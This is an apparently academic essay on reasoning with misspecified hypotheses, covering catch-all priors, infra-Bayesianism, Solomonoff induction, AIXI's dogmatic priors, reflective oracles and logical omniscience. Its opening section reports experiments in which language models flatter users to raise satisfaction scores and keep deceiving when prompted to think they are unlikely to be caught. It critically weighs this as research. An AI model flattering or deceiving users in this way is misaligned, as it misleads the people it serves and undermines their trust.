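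Xu and colleagues tested both theorems on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the first experiment, a model was given questions such as "I think the earth is flat, right?" and had to choose between agreeing and correcting. It was told to maximise a user satisfaction score, and each prompt showed its last ten choices and their scores. The researchers tried 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each. The results broadly matched the four outcomes above. The models were almost always honest where the theorem predicts honesty and almost always flattering where it predicts flattery. Their behaviour varied widely between runs when both approval rates were high, and they switched choices most often when both were low.

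This is weak evidence that the models share the agent's false assumption. Xu and colleagues say that training gives language models a prior that confuses satisfaction with agreement, but they didn't measure that prior. A much simpler rule, repeating an action that has just succeeded and dropping one that has just failed, would produce broadly the same pattern without any model of approval. A more direct test would be to show a language model long records in which both actions do well, then ask it to estimate each action's success rate. If it has the false assumption, the two estimates should add up to about 1.

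The second experiment supports the mechanism even less. Xu and colleagues used prompts to give the models beliefs about the risk of getting caught. The "overconfident" prompt put the risk below 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Models with this prompt kept deceiving nearly 100% of the time, even as the true risk approached certainty. Models with a prompt that put the risk above 90% almost never deceived, even when the true risk was zero. Since the researchers used the prompts to tell the models to hold their beliefs stubbornly, these results mostly show that the models followed instructions.

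Xu and colleagues recommend building AI systems that cannot represent a low risk of getting caught. This would work in their model because the agent would have a premise that errs on the safe side and that it can't correct. The designers would need to know in advance which errors are safe.

### Doubt about the list

None of these agents wonders whether its list of hypotheses is complete. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) distinguishes this doubt from the more familiar *ambiguity*, where an agent trusts that the truth is on its list but isn't sure which entry it is. Under *misspecification*, the truth may not be on the list. Agents in a Berk–Nash equilibrium may have a misspecified list, but they neither know nor worry about it.

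Formenti's players do worry. They treat each hypothesis as an approximation and value an action by imagining how badly it could go if the truth were somewhat different. In one version, the value of an action under a hypothesis Q is

the minimum, over all distributions P, of [expected payoff under P + λ × D(P ‖ Q)]

The second term penalises distributions far from Q, so that they matter less. λ measures the agent's trust in Q. When λ is very large, the formula reduces to the ordinary expected payoff, and when it is small, the agent is very cautious.

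An agent that fully trusts 0.2 values the coin reasoner's bet on tails at 20 cents. With a λ of 10, it values the bet at about 6 cents. With a λ of 5, the value falls to about minus 10 cents, because the agent evaluates the bet as though heads had a chance of about 36%. A sufficiently cautious agent therefore turns down the bet that was ruining the trusting one, but it would also turn it down if 0.2 were correct.

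This caution limits the damage from a false list without correcting it, since the agent still ends up favouring 0.2 over 0.9. The agent also takes λ and the measure of divergence as given. Caution can even keep an agent from trying the actions that would correct its false beliefs. Formenti cites an earlier result that, when players observe their own payoffs, greater aversion to ambiguity never removes a self-confirming equilibrium and can add new ones. This is because a player knows from experience what the usual action pays but has to guess what other actions would pay. Formenti finds that this pattern need not hold for aversion to misspecification. More informative feedback helps more reliably, because it leaves fewer false beliefs that fit what the player sees.

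### A catch-all hypothesis

The obvious repair is to keep some probability for "something else", which philosophers of science call a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the coin reasoner gives it 1% and splits the rest evenly between 0.2 and 0.9. To update on a toss, the reasoner needs to know how probable that result would be if something else were true, but the catch-all hypothesis doesn't specify this probability.

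The reasoner could decline to say how probable the tosses are under the catch-all. Bayes' rule would still give the odds of 0.2 against 0.9, but not the probability of either, because that depends on the missing number.

The reasoner could instead treat every sequence of tosses as equally probable under the catch-all, which is the same as assuming a fair coin. The coin is in fact fair, so the reasoner has added the truth to its list by accident. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the catch-all is favoured over 0.2 by about 100 million to one, despite starting with a probability of 1%. If the real chance of heads were 0.3, the closest hypothesis would again be 0.2, with a divergence of 0.028 against 0.082 for the catch-all, and the reasoner would become certain of 0.2 as before.

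Spreading the catch-all over every possible chance of heads would solve that problem too. But it would still treat the tosses as independent, so it could not learn that a machine alternates heads and tails, just as the reasoner with two hypotheses about the urn could not learn the repeating pattern of red and white balls. One can keep adding patterns, and Solomonoff induction adds every pattern that a computer can generate. At each stage, though, the catch-all covers only the possibilities that its likelihoods already describe.

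### Checking from outside

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good Bayesian practice already includes a step that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. After fitting a model, a statistician should simulate data from it and check whether the real data look similar. If they look very different, the model needs revision, even if its posterior probability is close to 1.

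The coin reasoner would fail such a check. If the chance of heads were 0.2, 100 tosses would produce 50 or more heads about once in 50 billion runs. The check reveals the problem, which the reasoner's posterior could never do, but it doesn't identify a better hypothesis.

Some Bayesians object that this check uses the same data twice, to fit the model and then to test it, and that it counts outcomes that never happened. Gelman and Shalizi hold that the check is meant to find where the model fails, not to give the model a probability. I see no good substitute for that purpose within Bayes' rule.

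The statistician has to decide which features of the data to compare. Suppose a reasoner allows every possible chance of heads, but the machine alternates heads and tails. After 100 tosses, the reasoner has settled near one half, and the number of heads is 50, exactly as expected. But the result has changed 99 times, where a fair coin would average about 50 changes. A statistician who never thought of counting changes would pass the model. The check also doesn't show what should replace a failed model, so in practice the statistician has to think of a replacement.

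Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, propose a different outside check, aimed at psychologists who use default priors. A 90% credible region is a range of values that has a 90% probability under the posterior. If the prior is wrong, such regions may contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues adjust the regions so that they contain it at the stated rate over repeated samples, whatever process generates the true values. This protects against a bad prior, but the guarantee depends on the model of the data being correct. For a reasoner that allows only 0.2 and 0.9, no adjustment can produce a region that contains 0.5.

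### Room for surprise

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's 2013 theory of growing awareness covers what happens when someone does think of a new possibility. Under their rule, called reverse Bayesianism, the agent should give the new possibility some probability without changing the relative probabilities of the old ones. If the coin reasoner thinks of the fair-coin hypothesis after 100 tosses, its odds for 0.2 over 0.9 stay at 3 trillion to one, and both lose some probability to 0.5.

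The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis gets. If it gets 1%, about 21 more tosses will typically bring it level with the 0.2 hypothesis, and after that it will pull ahead. If it gets zero, no number of tosses will raise it. The rule also doesn't explain where the new hypothesis came from, so it helps only a reasoner that has already thought of the right one.

Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that hasn't had the idea but suspects that there is one to be had. It can't list the possibilities it is missing. Instead it estimates, for each action, the chance ξ that the action will produce something inexplicable, and it puts a single value v* on the discovery. The value of an action is then

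ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (the value of the action if nothing inexplicable happens)

This gives the Aitions a possible reason to skip the ritual. Suppose they value each day at 90% of the day before, so that praying forever is worth 90, and that only a missed morning could surprise them. If they put the chance of surprise at 1%, they should skip a morning only if they value the discovery at more than 981. At 10%, the threshold falls to 171. Halpern and colleagues point out that exploring for surprises appeals to an agent mainly when its familiar options are poor, and the Aitions are content with theirs.

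An agent of this kind can escape a trap that would hold an ordinary Bayesian forever. But it has to be given ξ, v* and the rule for revising ξ after each observation. If ξ is zero for every action, the agent behaves exactly as if it were unaware of its own ignorance. It is also hard to see what evidence the agent could use to find the right value of a discovery it can't describe.

### Sets of distributions

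In infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, a hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, rather than a single distribution that gives a probability to every possible observation. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set. Economists have studied this rule since Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989.

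A hypothesis that covers a range of chances can be true even when each simple hypothesis is false. The coin reasoner might replace its two hypotheses with the claim that the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, which includes the fair coin. It would refuse to stake 3 dollars to win 1 on tails, because if the chance of heads were 0.9 it would lose an average of 2.60 dollars a toss. It would stake 1 dollar to win 10 on heads, because even if the chance were 0.2 it would gain an average of 1.20 dollars a toss.

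With sets, a hypothesis can also describe part of the world and leave the rest open. "Every second toss is heads" is such a hypothesis, if the set includes every way the other tosses could go. An agent that learns it can profit on every second toss, even if the process behind the others is too complicated for it to model. An ordinary Bayesian would need a hypothesis about all the tosses.

Updating is harder than in the ordinary case. If the agent simply conditionalizes each distribution in the set, it may abandon a plan it judged best at the start, because the worst case can change as evidence comes in. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by adding to each hypothesis a record of the payoffs in situations that the evidence has ruled out.

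This is the most thorough of the remedies, because the agent no longer needs an exact description of its world among its hypotheses. It still needs a true description, though, and it can't question the worst-case rule it chooses by. The set of all distributions is always true, but it is useless for betting because every bet loses in the worst case. A narrower set gives more guidance but can be false. Suppose a coin lands heads 95% of the time, but the agent only allows for a probability of heads between 20% and 90%. It will stake 1 dollar to win 12 on tails, expecting to gain at least 30 cents a toss on average, but it will lose an average of 35 cents.

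## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: a prior over every computable world

A reasoner can try to make sure the truth is among its hypotheses by including everything a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed such a prior in 1964, and predicting with it is called **Solomonoff induction**.

The data are a string of zeros and ones, such as a record of coin tosses. The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A program's weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. The prior probability that the data begin with a string x is

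M(x) = the sum, over all programs p whose output begins with x, of 2^(−length of p)

This is also the probability that the machine's output begins with x if it is fed coin tosses instead of a program. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Short programs get most of the weight, which builds a version of Occam's razor into the prior.

### A limit on mistakes

For a reasoner that only predicts, this prior guarantees a minimum probability for any computable sequence. Let K be the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), however much of the sequence has appeared.

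M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the reasoner gave to each bit just before seeing it. Suppose the reasoner always predicts the bit it considers more probable. Whenever it is wrong, the bit that appeared had a probability of 1/2 or less, so each mistake at least halves M(x). After n mistakes M(x) is at most 2^(−n), so n can't exceed K. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same limit. If the shortest program for alternating heads and tails takes 20 bits, the reasoner will never make more than 20 mistakes about such a sequence.

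A similar bound covers worlds that involve chance, as long as some program can calculate the probabilities. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the reasoner's expected Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true probabilities add up to at most K bits over all time. The misspecified reasoner that settled on a 0.2 chance of heads for a fair coin lost 0.223 nats on every toss. With Solomonoff's prior, the total loss on a fair coin is finite, so the loss per toss shrinks towards zero.

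These bounds depend on the machine, because a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. But any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. If the translator is c bits long, switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most c bits and so raises the bound on mistakes by at most c. Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, in this sense, prediction works with any universal machine.

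The correction can take a long time. A reasoner that makes one prediction a day could finish making its extra mistakes in under three years with a 1,000-bit translator, but could take 2,700 years with a million-bit one. The extra mistakes eventually stop because the next bit arrives whatever the reasoner predicted, and programs that predict the wrong bit lose their weight.

The guarantee still depends on the premise that the world is computable. If no program can calculate the true chances, the reasoner may never learn them. But it will do nearly as well as any computable predictor, since its total loss in bits can exceed that predictor's by at most the length of the predictor's program.

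No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever do so. One can run more programs for longer, and the running total will rise towards M(x), but one can't tell how close it is. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) work out how uncomputable different versions of the prior are.

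The online essay *Against strong bayesianism* argues that this ideal has little to do with thinking, because such a reasoner must list every possible program and simulate each universe up to the latest piece of evidence, which isn't reasoning. A commenter compares Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine with the maximum possible efficiency. The equations of thermodynamics don't improve a car by themselves, but a good engine designer knows them. I think the essay is right that the ideal gives people little practical advice. It is still useful for finding out which errors would survive unlimited computation.

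### From predicting to acting

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action in 2000, with an ideal agent called **AIXI**. At each step the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given all earlier observations and rewards and the agent's actions so far. AIXI weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest description, and averages them into a **universal mixture**, written ξ.

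A policy specifies an action for every possible history. Its value is the expected total of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This value is scaled to run from 0, for no reward, to 1, for the maximum reward forever. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ.

As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Laurent Orseau pointed out that AIXI's actions affect what it sees, whereas a sequence predictor is passive. He proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense.

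### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed how much damage a bad choice of machine can do. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small positive number ε. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it zero reward for ever, which they call "hell". The new prior combines the two:

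ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ

This **dogmatic prior** is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some positive weight. The theorem is that whenever the agent has followed π so far and π's value under ξ is greater than ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one under ξ′.

The proof is short. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation favours either. Their shares of the posterior stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). The agent then compares its options:

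value of following π ≥ π's value under ξ > ε

value of any other action ≤ 1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 < ε

Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.3 per pull and the right one gives 0.9, but the agent starts out about 99% sure that the right lever leads to hell. Once it has learned the left lever's reward, it values pulling that lever at about 0.3 and pulling the right one at less than 0.01, so it keeps pulling the left lever. After a million pulls it is still about 99% sure. A single pull of the right lever would refute the belief, because the belief assigns zero probability to a reward of 0.9.

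The Aitions, who never dared to skip their ritual before dawn, were in a similar position, except that they were certain of their theory. This agent is certain of neither hypothesis, and the true environment is among those it considers. It fails because, given its prior, the only informative experiment has a very low expected reward.

The same change of prior would hardly matter for a predictor. ξ′ gives every string of data at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ does, so switching to ξ′ adds at most log₂(2/ε) bits to the bound on total loss. If ε is 0.01, this is less than 8 bits.

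The theorem no longer applies if π's value under ξ falls to ε or below. The agent then has little reward to lose by trying something else, and may do so. A commenter in the online discussion *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad* considers an agent whose dogma is to keep printing "I am stupid". Its operators could free it by withholding reward for long enough. But if ε is tiny, an occasional stray reward from a hardware fault might be enough to keep it printing.

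A very short-sighted agent is also safe. If AIXI values only the next reward and gets one for each correct prediction, it predicts well with any universal prior, because hell would affect only later rewards, which it doesn't value. With a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior can keep it to a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

Leike and Hutter also describe an **indifference prior**, for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. The machine that defines this prior scrambles each of the agent's actions with a random bit before it takes effect. The agent therefore expects the same results whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. Leike's thesis adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

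### Guarantees that exclude nothing

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is **Pareto optimal**, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds whichever universal machine defines AIXI's prior, so it also holds for an agent with a dogmatic prior. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves a similar result for universal prediction.

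Leike and Hutter show that this is because *every* policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. If a rival policy differs from a policy π, there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes π's action and 0 at every later step if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it can't Pareto dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action.

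So Pareto optimality doesn't count in favour of AIXI, or against an agent that sits still forever. The class of environments is so wide that, for any choice an agent might make, some computable world rewards it and punishes the alternatives. The prior has to determine how much weight that world gets.

One could try to exclude dogmatic priors by finding a natural universal machine. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by asking how easily each machine can simulate the others and looking for a stable weighting of them all, but no such weighting exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines that have short translators to and from some reference machine. But someone has to choose the reference machine, and a dogmatic machine can also have short translators to and from it. With an ε of 0.01, the translator that runs the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 bits.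 The length of the translator in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated π is, and "always pull the left lever" is very simple.

Several people in the online discussion expect that an ordinary programming language such as C++ would avoid the problem. I find this plausible, since the dogmatic machine is built to give one strange world a short program. But as one of them points out, this is an intuition and hasn't been proved.

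### Exploration and its price

If the agent's prior discourages it from running the decisive test, its designers can make it run the test anyway. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time but adds bursts of exploration. Whichever universal machine is used, the average gap between the value BayesExp achieves and the best value available shrinks to zero. Other designs reward the agent for gaining knowledge, or have it act on optimistic hypotheses until the evidence rules them out.

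Under **Thompson sampling**, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as though that environment were real, then draws again. In the lever example, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary part of the prior. Eventually, one of these draws leads the agent to try the right lever. It gets 0.9, and the probability of ν drops to zero.

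But if ν were true, the same pull would make the agent lose everything. The guarantee for BayesExp doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the gap between how well the agent does and the best it can do from its current position. Once the agent falls into a trap where no action earns any reward, every action is equally good, so the gap is zero. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A commenter in the online discussion says that an agent that eventually tries every course of action will eventually try one that kills it.

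No rate of exploration is right for every prior. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step and could make one change that would permanently either raise this to 0.9 or reduce it to 0. If the agent puts the chance of a drop to 0 at 40%, the change has an expected reward of 0.54 per step and the agent should make it, but at 50% the expected reward is only 0.45 and it should not. If the agent can't get evidence about the outcome without making the change, it has to rely on its prior to decide.

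Another participant in the discussion suggests a supervised learning phase, in which operators force the agent to produce various outputs until it gives up its belief in hell. The reply is that the operators can't know when they have forced enough exploration. The agent might also believe that wonderful things will happen if someone blows up the sun, and no training phase could safely test that.

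AIXI-like agents don't need this help in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the full state of its world and can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A Bayes-optimal agent comes to act as well as possible there if it also looks further ahead over time. Forced exploration makes good sense in such worlds. Elsewhere, it replaces trust in the prior with the assumption that mistakes are survivable, and an agent that tests this assumption may make a mistake it can't recover from.

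### Whose prior judges the agent

The agent that keeps pulling the left lever is doing nothing wrong by its own prior, since its policy has the highest expected reward under that prior. One can call it a failure only by judging it by other beliefs.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that makes the choice of universal machine explicit. It averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same machine defines both AIXI's prior and the prior used in the test. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any AIXI, there is also a universal prior under which it scores almost 0 while some other policy scores almost 1. Under another universal prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

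Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that a prior the designer builds into an agent is part of the algorithm being evaluated, so it makes little sense to score the agent against that prior. They instead score the agent against the beliefs of the designer, or of some third party, about how the world works, what state it is in and what the designer wants. These beliefs may be uncertain because the designer lacks information or hasn't yet had time to write the answer down precisely.

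They define the agent's performance V as its expected return under those beliefs, and compare it with two reference points. The *baseline value* is what the designer expects if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

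In the example, a person gradually moves the state of a small grid world towards a square they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with an expected return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

This helps distinguish dogmas that Leike and Hutter's theorem treats alike. An agent devoted to doing nothing would score about the baseline, making it useless but harmless. An agent devoted to dismantling whatever people have built could score near the orthogonal value, even though it too is optimal under its own prior.

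I think Marklund and colleagues are right to judge the agent from outside, but their definition includes no check on the designer's prior. A designer who is wrongly confident that an action is safe will expect a good return from an agent that takes it. The choice of machine also matters again, because they define the orthogonal value using the simplest probability distribution over courses of events, and what counts as simple depends on the programming language. They argue informally that the common languages all give a suitably bad reference point. In the computer game Minecraft, for instance, 12 symbols of Python are enough to describe completely random arrangements of blocks but almost certainly too few to describe a pleasant city. They concede that someone could construct a language in which the best possible city is the simplest state, but call such cases pathological.

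### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypothesis space also leaves out worlds that contain an AIXI. Its hypotheses are roughly the environments that programs can generate, and AIXI is not computable. If two AIXIs meet, each has a misspecified model of the world, so the guarantees about learning no longer apply.

Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve this. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out the best response to their own list. If Ann's best response isn't on Bob's list, Bob can add it. But this changes Bob's beliefs, so his new best response may not be on Ann's list. When Ann adds that, her best response may change too. Game theorists call this the **grain-of-truth problem**, because each player's prior needs to give some probability to what the other really does. A solution has to be a class of hypotheses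 that already contains the best responses to itself.

**Reflective oracles**, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, make such a class possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine T outputs 1 greater than p?", where T may consult the oracle too. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

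The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer by a fair coin toss, which makes the machine's chance of outputting 1 exactly 1/2.

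Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can satisfy all these conditions at once. Machines that consult it can reason as AIXI does about other machines that consult it, so their hypotheses include worlds that contain such agents.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that model themselves. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. **Embedded agents** predict their own actions and observations, and each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

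Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, the reflective universal inductor or RUI. It answers questions about a single universal mixture, whose hypotheses are machines that can consult the RUI. They prove that such an oracle exists too. The two have different costs:

| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How likely a given machine is to output 1 | How likely the next bit is under the shared mixture |
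| Computations that never finish | The oracle can assign their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Their missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Can look ahead without limit | Looks a finite number of steps ahead, with approximate values |

For example, suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may treat the machine's chance of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. In either framework, the agents need an oracle that no real computer could provide, and a machine with the same oracle must be able to generate the rest of their world.

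Even when these assumptions hold, a bad prior can trap an agent. Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. They adapt the idea of dogmatic beliefs to construct a universal machine and a computable environment in which such an agent never settles on the best response, even by its own beliefs. The agent fails in this way although it gave the true universe some probability from the start.

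Agents that look further and further ahead, with smaller and smaller errors, avoid this failure. When several of them interact, they approach an equilibrium much like a self-confirming one, so they can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

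## A reasoner who knows every consequence of its premises

People often discover that a premise is false by reasoning from it until they reach something they can't accept. Bertrand Russell, for example, showed that one of Frege's axioms was false by deriving a contradiction from it. A Bayesian reasoner that obeys the probability axioms can't make this kind of discovery, because those axioms require it to know in advance everything its premises imply.

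In the version given by Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, the axioms are that every logical truth has probability 1, that no probability is negative, and that if two claims logically exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Now suppose that A implies B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so

P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1

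Since P(not-B) is 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B). The reasoner must be at least as confident of B as of A, however long the proof of B from A. Philosophers call this **logical omniscience**.

Suppose a person is 95% sure of each of three premises, then works out that together they imply a claim she considers only 20% likely. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 15%, so the claim should have a probability of at least 85%. Her probabilities are inconsistent, and she has to lower her confidence in a premise or raise her confidence in the claim. A reasoner who knows every consequence of its premises never has to make this correction, because its probabilities are consistent from the start. Its premises may still be false, but if it gives a false theory a probability of 95%, it has already allowed for every objection that thought alone could produce, and only new evidence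 can lower the figure.

The axioms of arithmetic settle whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even or odd, so a logically omniscient reasoner that is certain of the axioms gives "even" a probability of either 0 or 1. Most people who haven't seen the calculation would say 1/2.

### Mercury's orbit

Bayesians usually accepted omniscience as a harmless simplification in a theory about learning from experience. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a case in which it does harm. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly from orbit to orbit, and astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that it shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists counted this strongly in the theory's favour. Call the theory T and the observed motion E. Everyone already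 knew E, so its probability was 1, and conditionalizing on it changes nothing:

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T) / 1 = P(T)

This is the **problem of old evidence**. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), attributes it to the assumption of logical omniscience. Einstein hadn't designed his theory (T) to fit the known facts about Mercury's orbit (E), and his confidence rose when he learned that T implies E. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it thought of T.

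Garber therefore lets the reasoner be unsure of the implication. He treats "T implies E" as a new atomic sentence, which means that the probability calculus ignores its inner structure, just as it ignores the structure of "it is raining". The axioms then leave its probability open. To make such sentences behave like implications, Garber adds one constraint:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

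In other words, A and "A implies B" can't both be true unless B is. Garber proves that a reasoner can obey this constraint and still be uncertain about almost every implication. He gives an example in which E has probability 1 and the rest of the probability is divided as follows:

| | "T implies E" is true | "T implies E" is false |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

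The probability of T starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the reasoner learns that T implies E, only the left-hand column remains, and the probability of T rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The rise depends on the numbers in the table, which the reasoner has to supply. If they were 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, the probability of T would again start at 0.4, but the same discovery would lower it to 0.25. The discovery raises the probability of T only if the reasoner thought the implication more likely if T is true than if T is false. Garber says he couldn't find an illuminating general account of when it is reasonable to think so.

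His constraint has a larger effect when a theory has a consequence that the reasoner finds hard to believe. Suppose T and "T implies E" each have a probability of 0.4, but E has a probability of only 0.05. Under the constraint, the probability that T and "T implies E" are both true can be at most 0.05. After learning the implication, the reasoner must therefore lower the probability of T to at most 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. So this reasoner, unlike an omniscient one, can lose confidence in a premise by learning what it implies.

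Garber contrasts this with a looser proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, in which a reasoner that discovers an implication adjusts its probabilities until they are coherent again. If T has a probability of 0.4 and "T and E" has 0.2, a reasoner that learns that T implies E must make the two equal. It could lower T to 0.2, raise "T and E" to 0.4 or move both to 0.3. Coherence alone doesn't determine whether to give up the premise or accept the consequence. Garber's reasoner has an answer because its prior already covers the case in which the implication holds, but the quality of that answer depends on the prior.

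### Howson's objections

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of this kind can work. One objection is that Garber's reasoner is coherent only if the internal structure of its atomic sentences is ignored. It must be certain of "if A then B" when that is a tautology, yet it may doubt the sentence "A implies B". Garber replies that one can know that something is true without knowing that it is true by logic alone. That removes the contradiction, but the reasoner is still partly logically omniscient. Drawing on Ellery Eells, Skipper and Bjerring point out in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that even a few atomic sentences can be combined into tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise, and that Garber's reasoner must be certain of them all.

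Howson also finds it bizarre that a theory of gravity could gain support from "T implies E", which logicians can translate into a statement of pure arithmetic. This is less strange than it sounds, because the reasoner already has the astronomers' measurements and learns from the proof that the theory implies them.

Howson's main objection is that physicists, including Einstein, took Mercury's motion itself to support relativity. He explains this support with likelihoods: relativity predicts the motion almost exactly, while the older theory makes it extremely improbable. If the motion were 10,000 times as probable under relativity, prior odds of 1 to 100 on relativity would become 100 to 1 in its favour. To get these likelihoods, Howson considers only what each theory predicts and ignores the fact that the result is already known. He can do this because he treats probability as a relation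 between claims, like logical implication, rather than as anyone's current degree of belief. He also sees no need to give up omniscience, arguing that no machine can identify every logical truth, yet nobody proposes weakening deductive logic for that reason.

Howson has the better account of how strongly Mercury's motion supports relativity, but it doesn't explain why Einstein became more confident in the theory in 1915. Howson agrees that the cause was almost certainly Einstein's discovery that relativity implies this motion, but Howson's own ideal reasoner could never make that discovery. Anyone who wants to model a reasoner that re-examines its premises by thinking still needs something like Garber's account.

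### Omniscience as an ideal

Declan Smithies argues that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the empirical world, and that people fall short of this standard. On his view, the logical facts themselves give everyone enough reason to believe them, and an ideally rational person believes whatever they have enough reason to believe.

David Christensen gives a more concrete argument. In his example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she isn't confident that she is in danger. She has all the evidence she needs, so the fault must be in her reasoning. Every theorem of elementary logic can be reached through a series of equally simple steps, so a person who never made Kelly's mistake would know every such theorem.

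Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show how hard it is to require the simple steps without the rest. Take a long proof in which each line obviously implies the next. A reasoner that respects every obvious implication must have

P(line 1) ≤ P(line 2) ≤ … ≤ P(last line)

so it must be at least as confident of the last line as of the first. A full calculation of the trillionth digit of pi is a proof like this. If a reasoner is certain of the axioms and respects every step, it must be certain of the digit too, even if it has never done the calculation.

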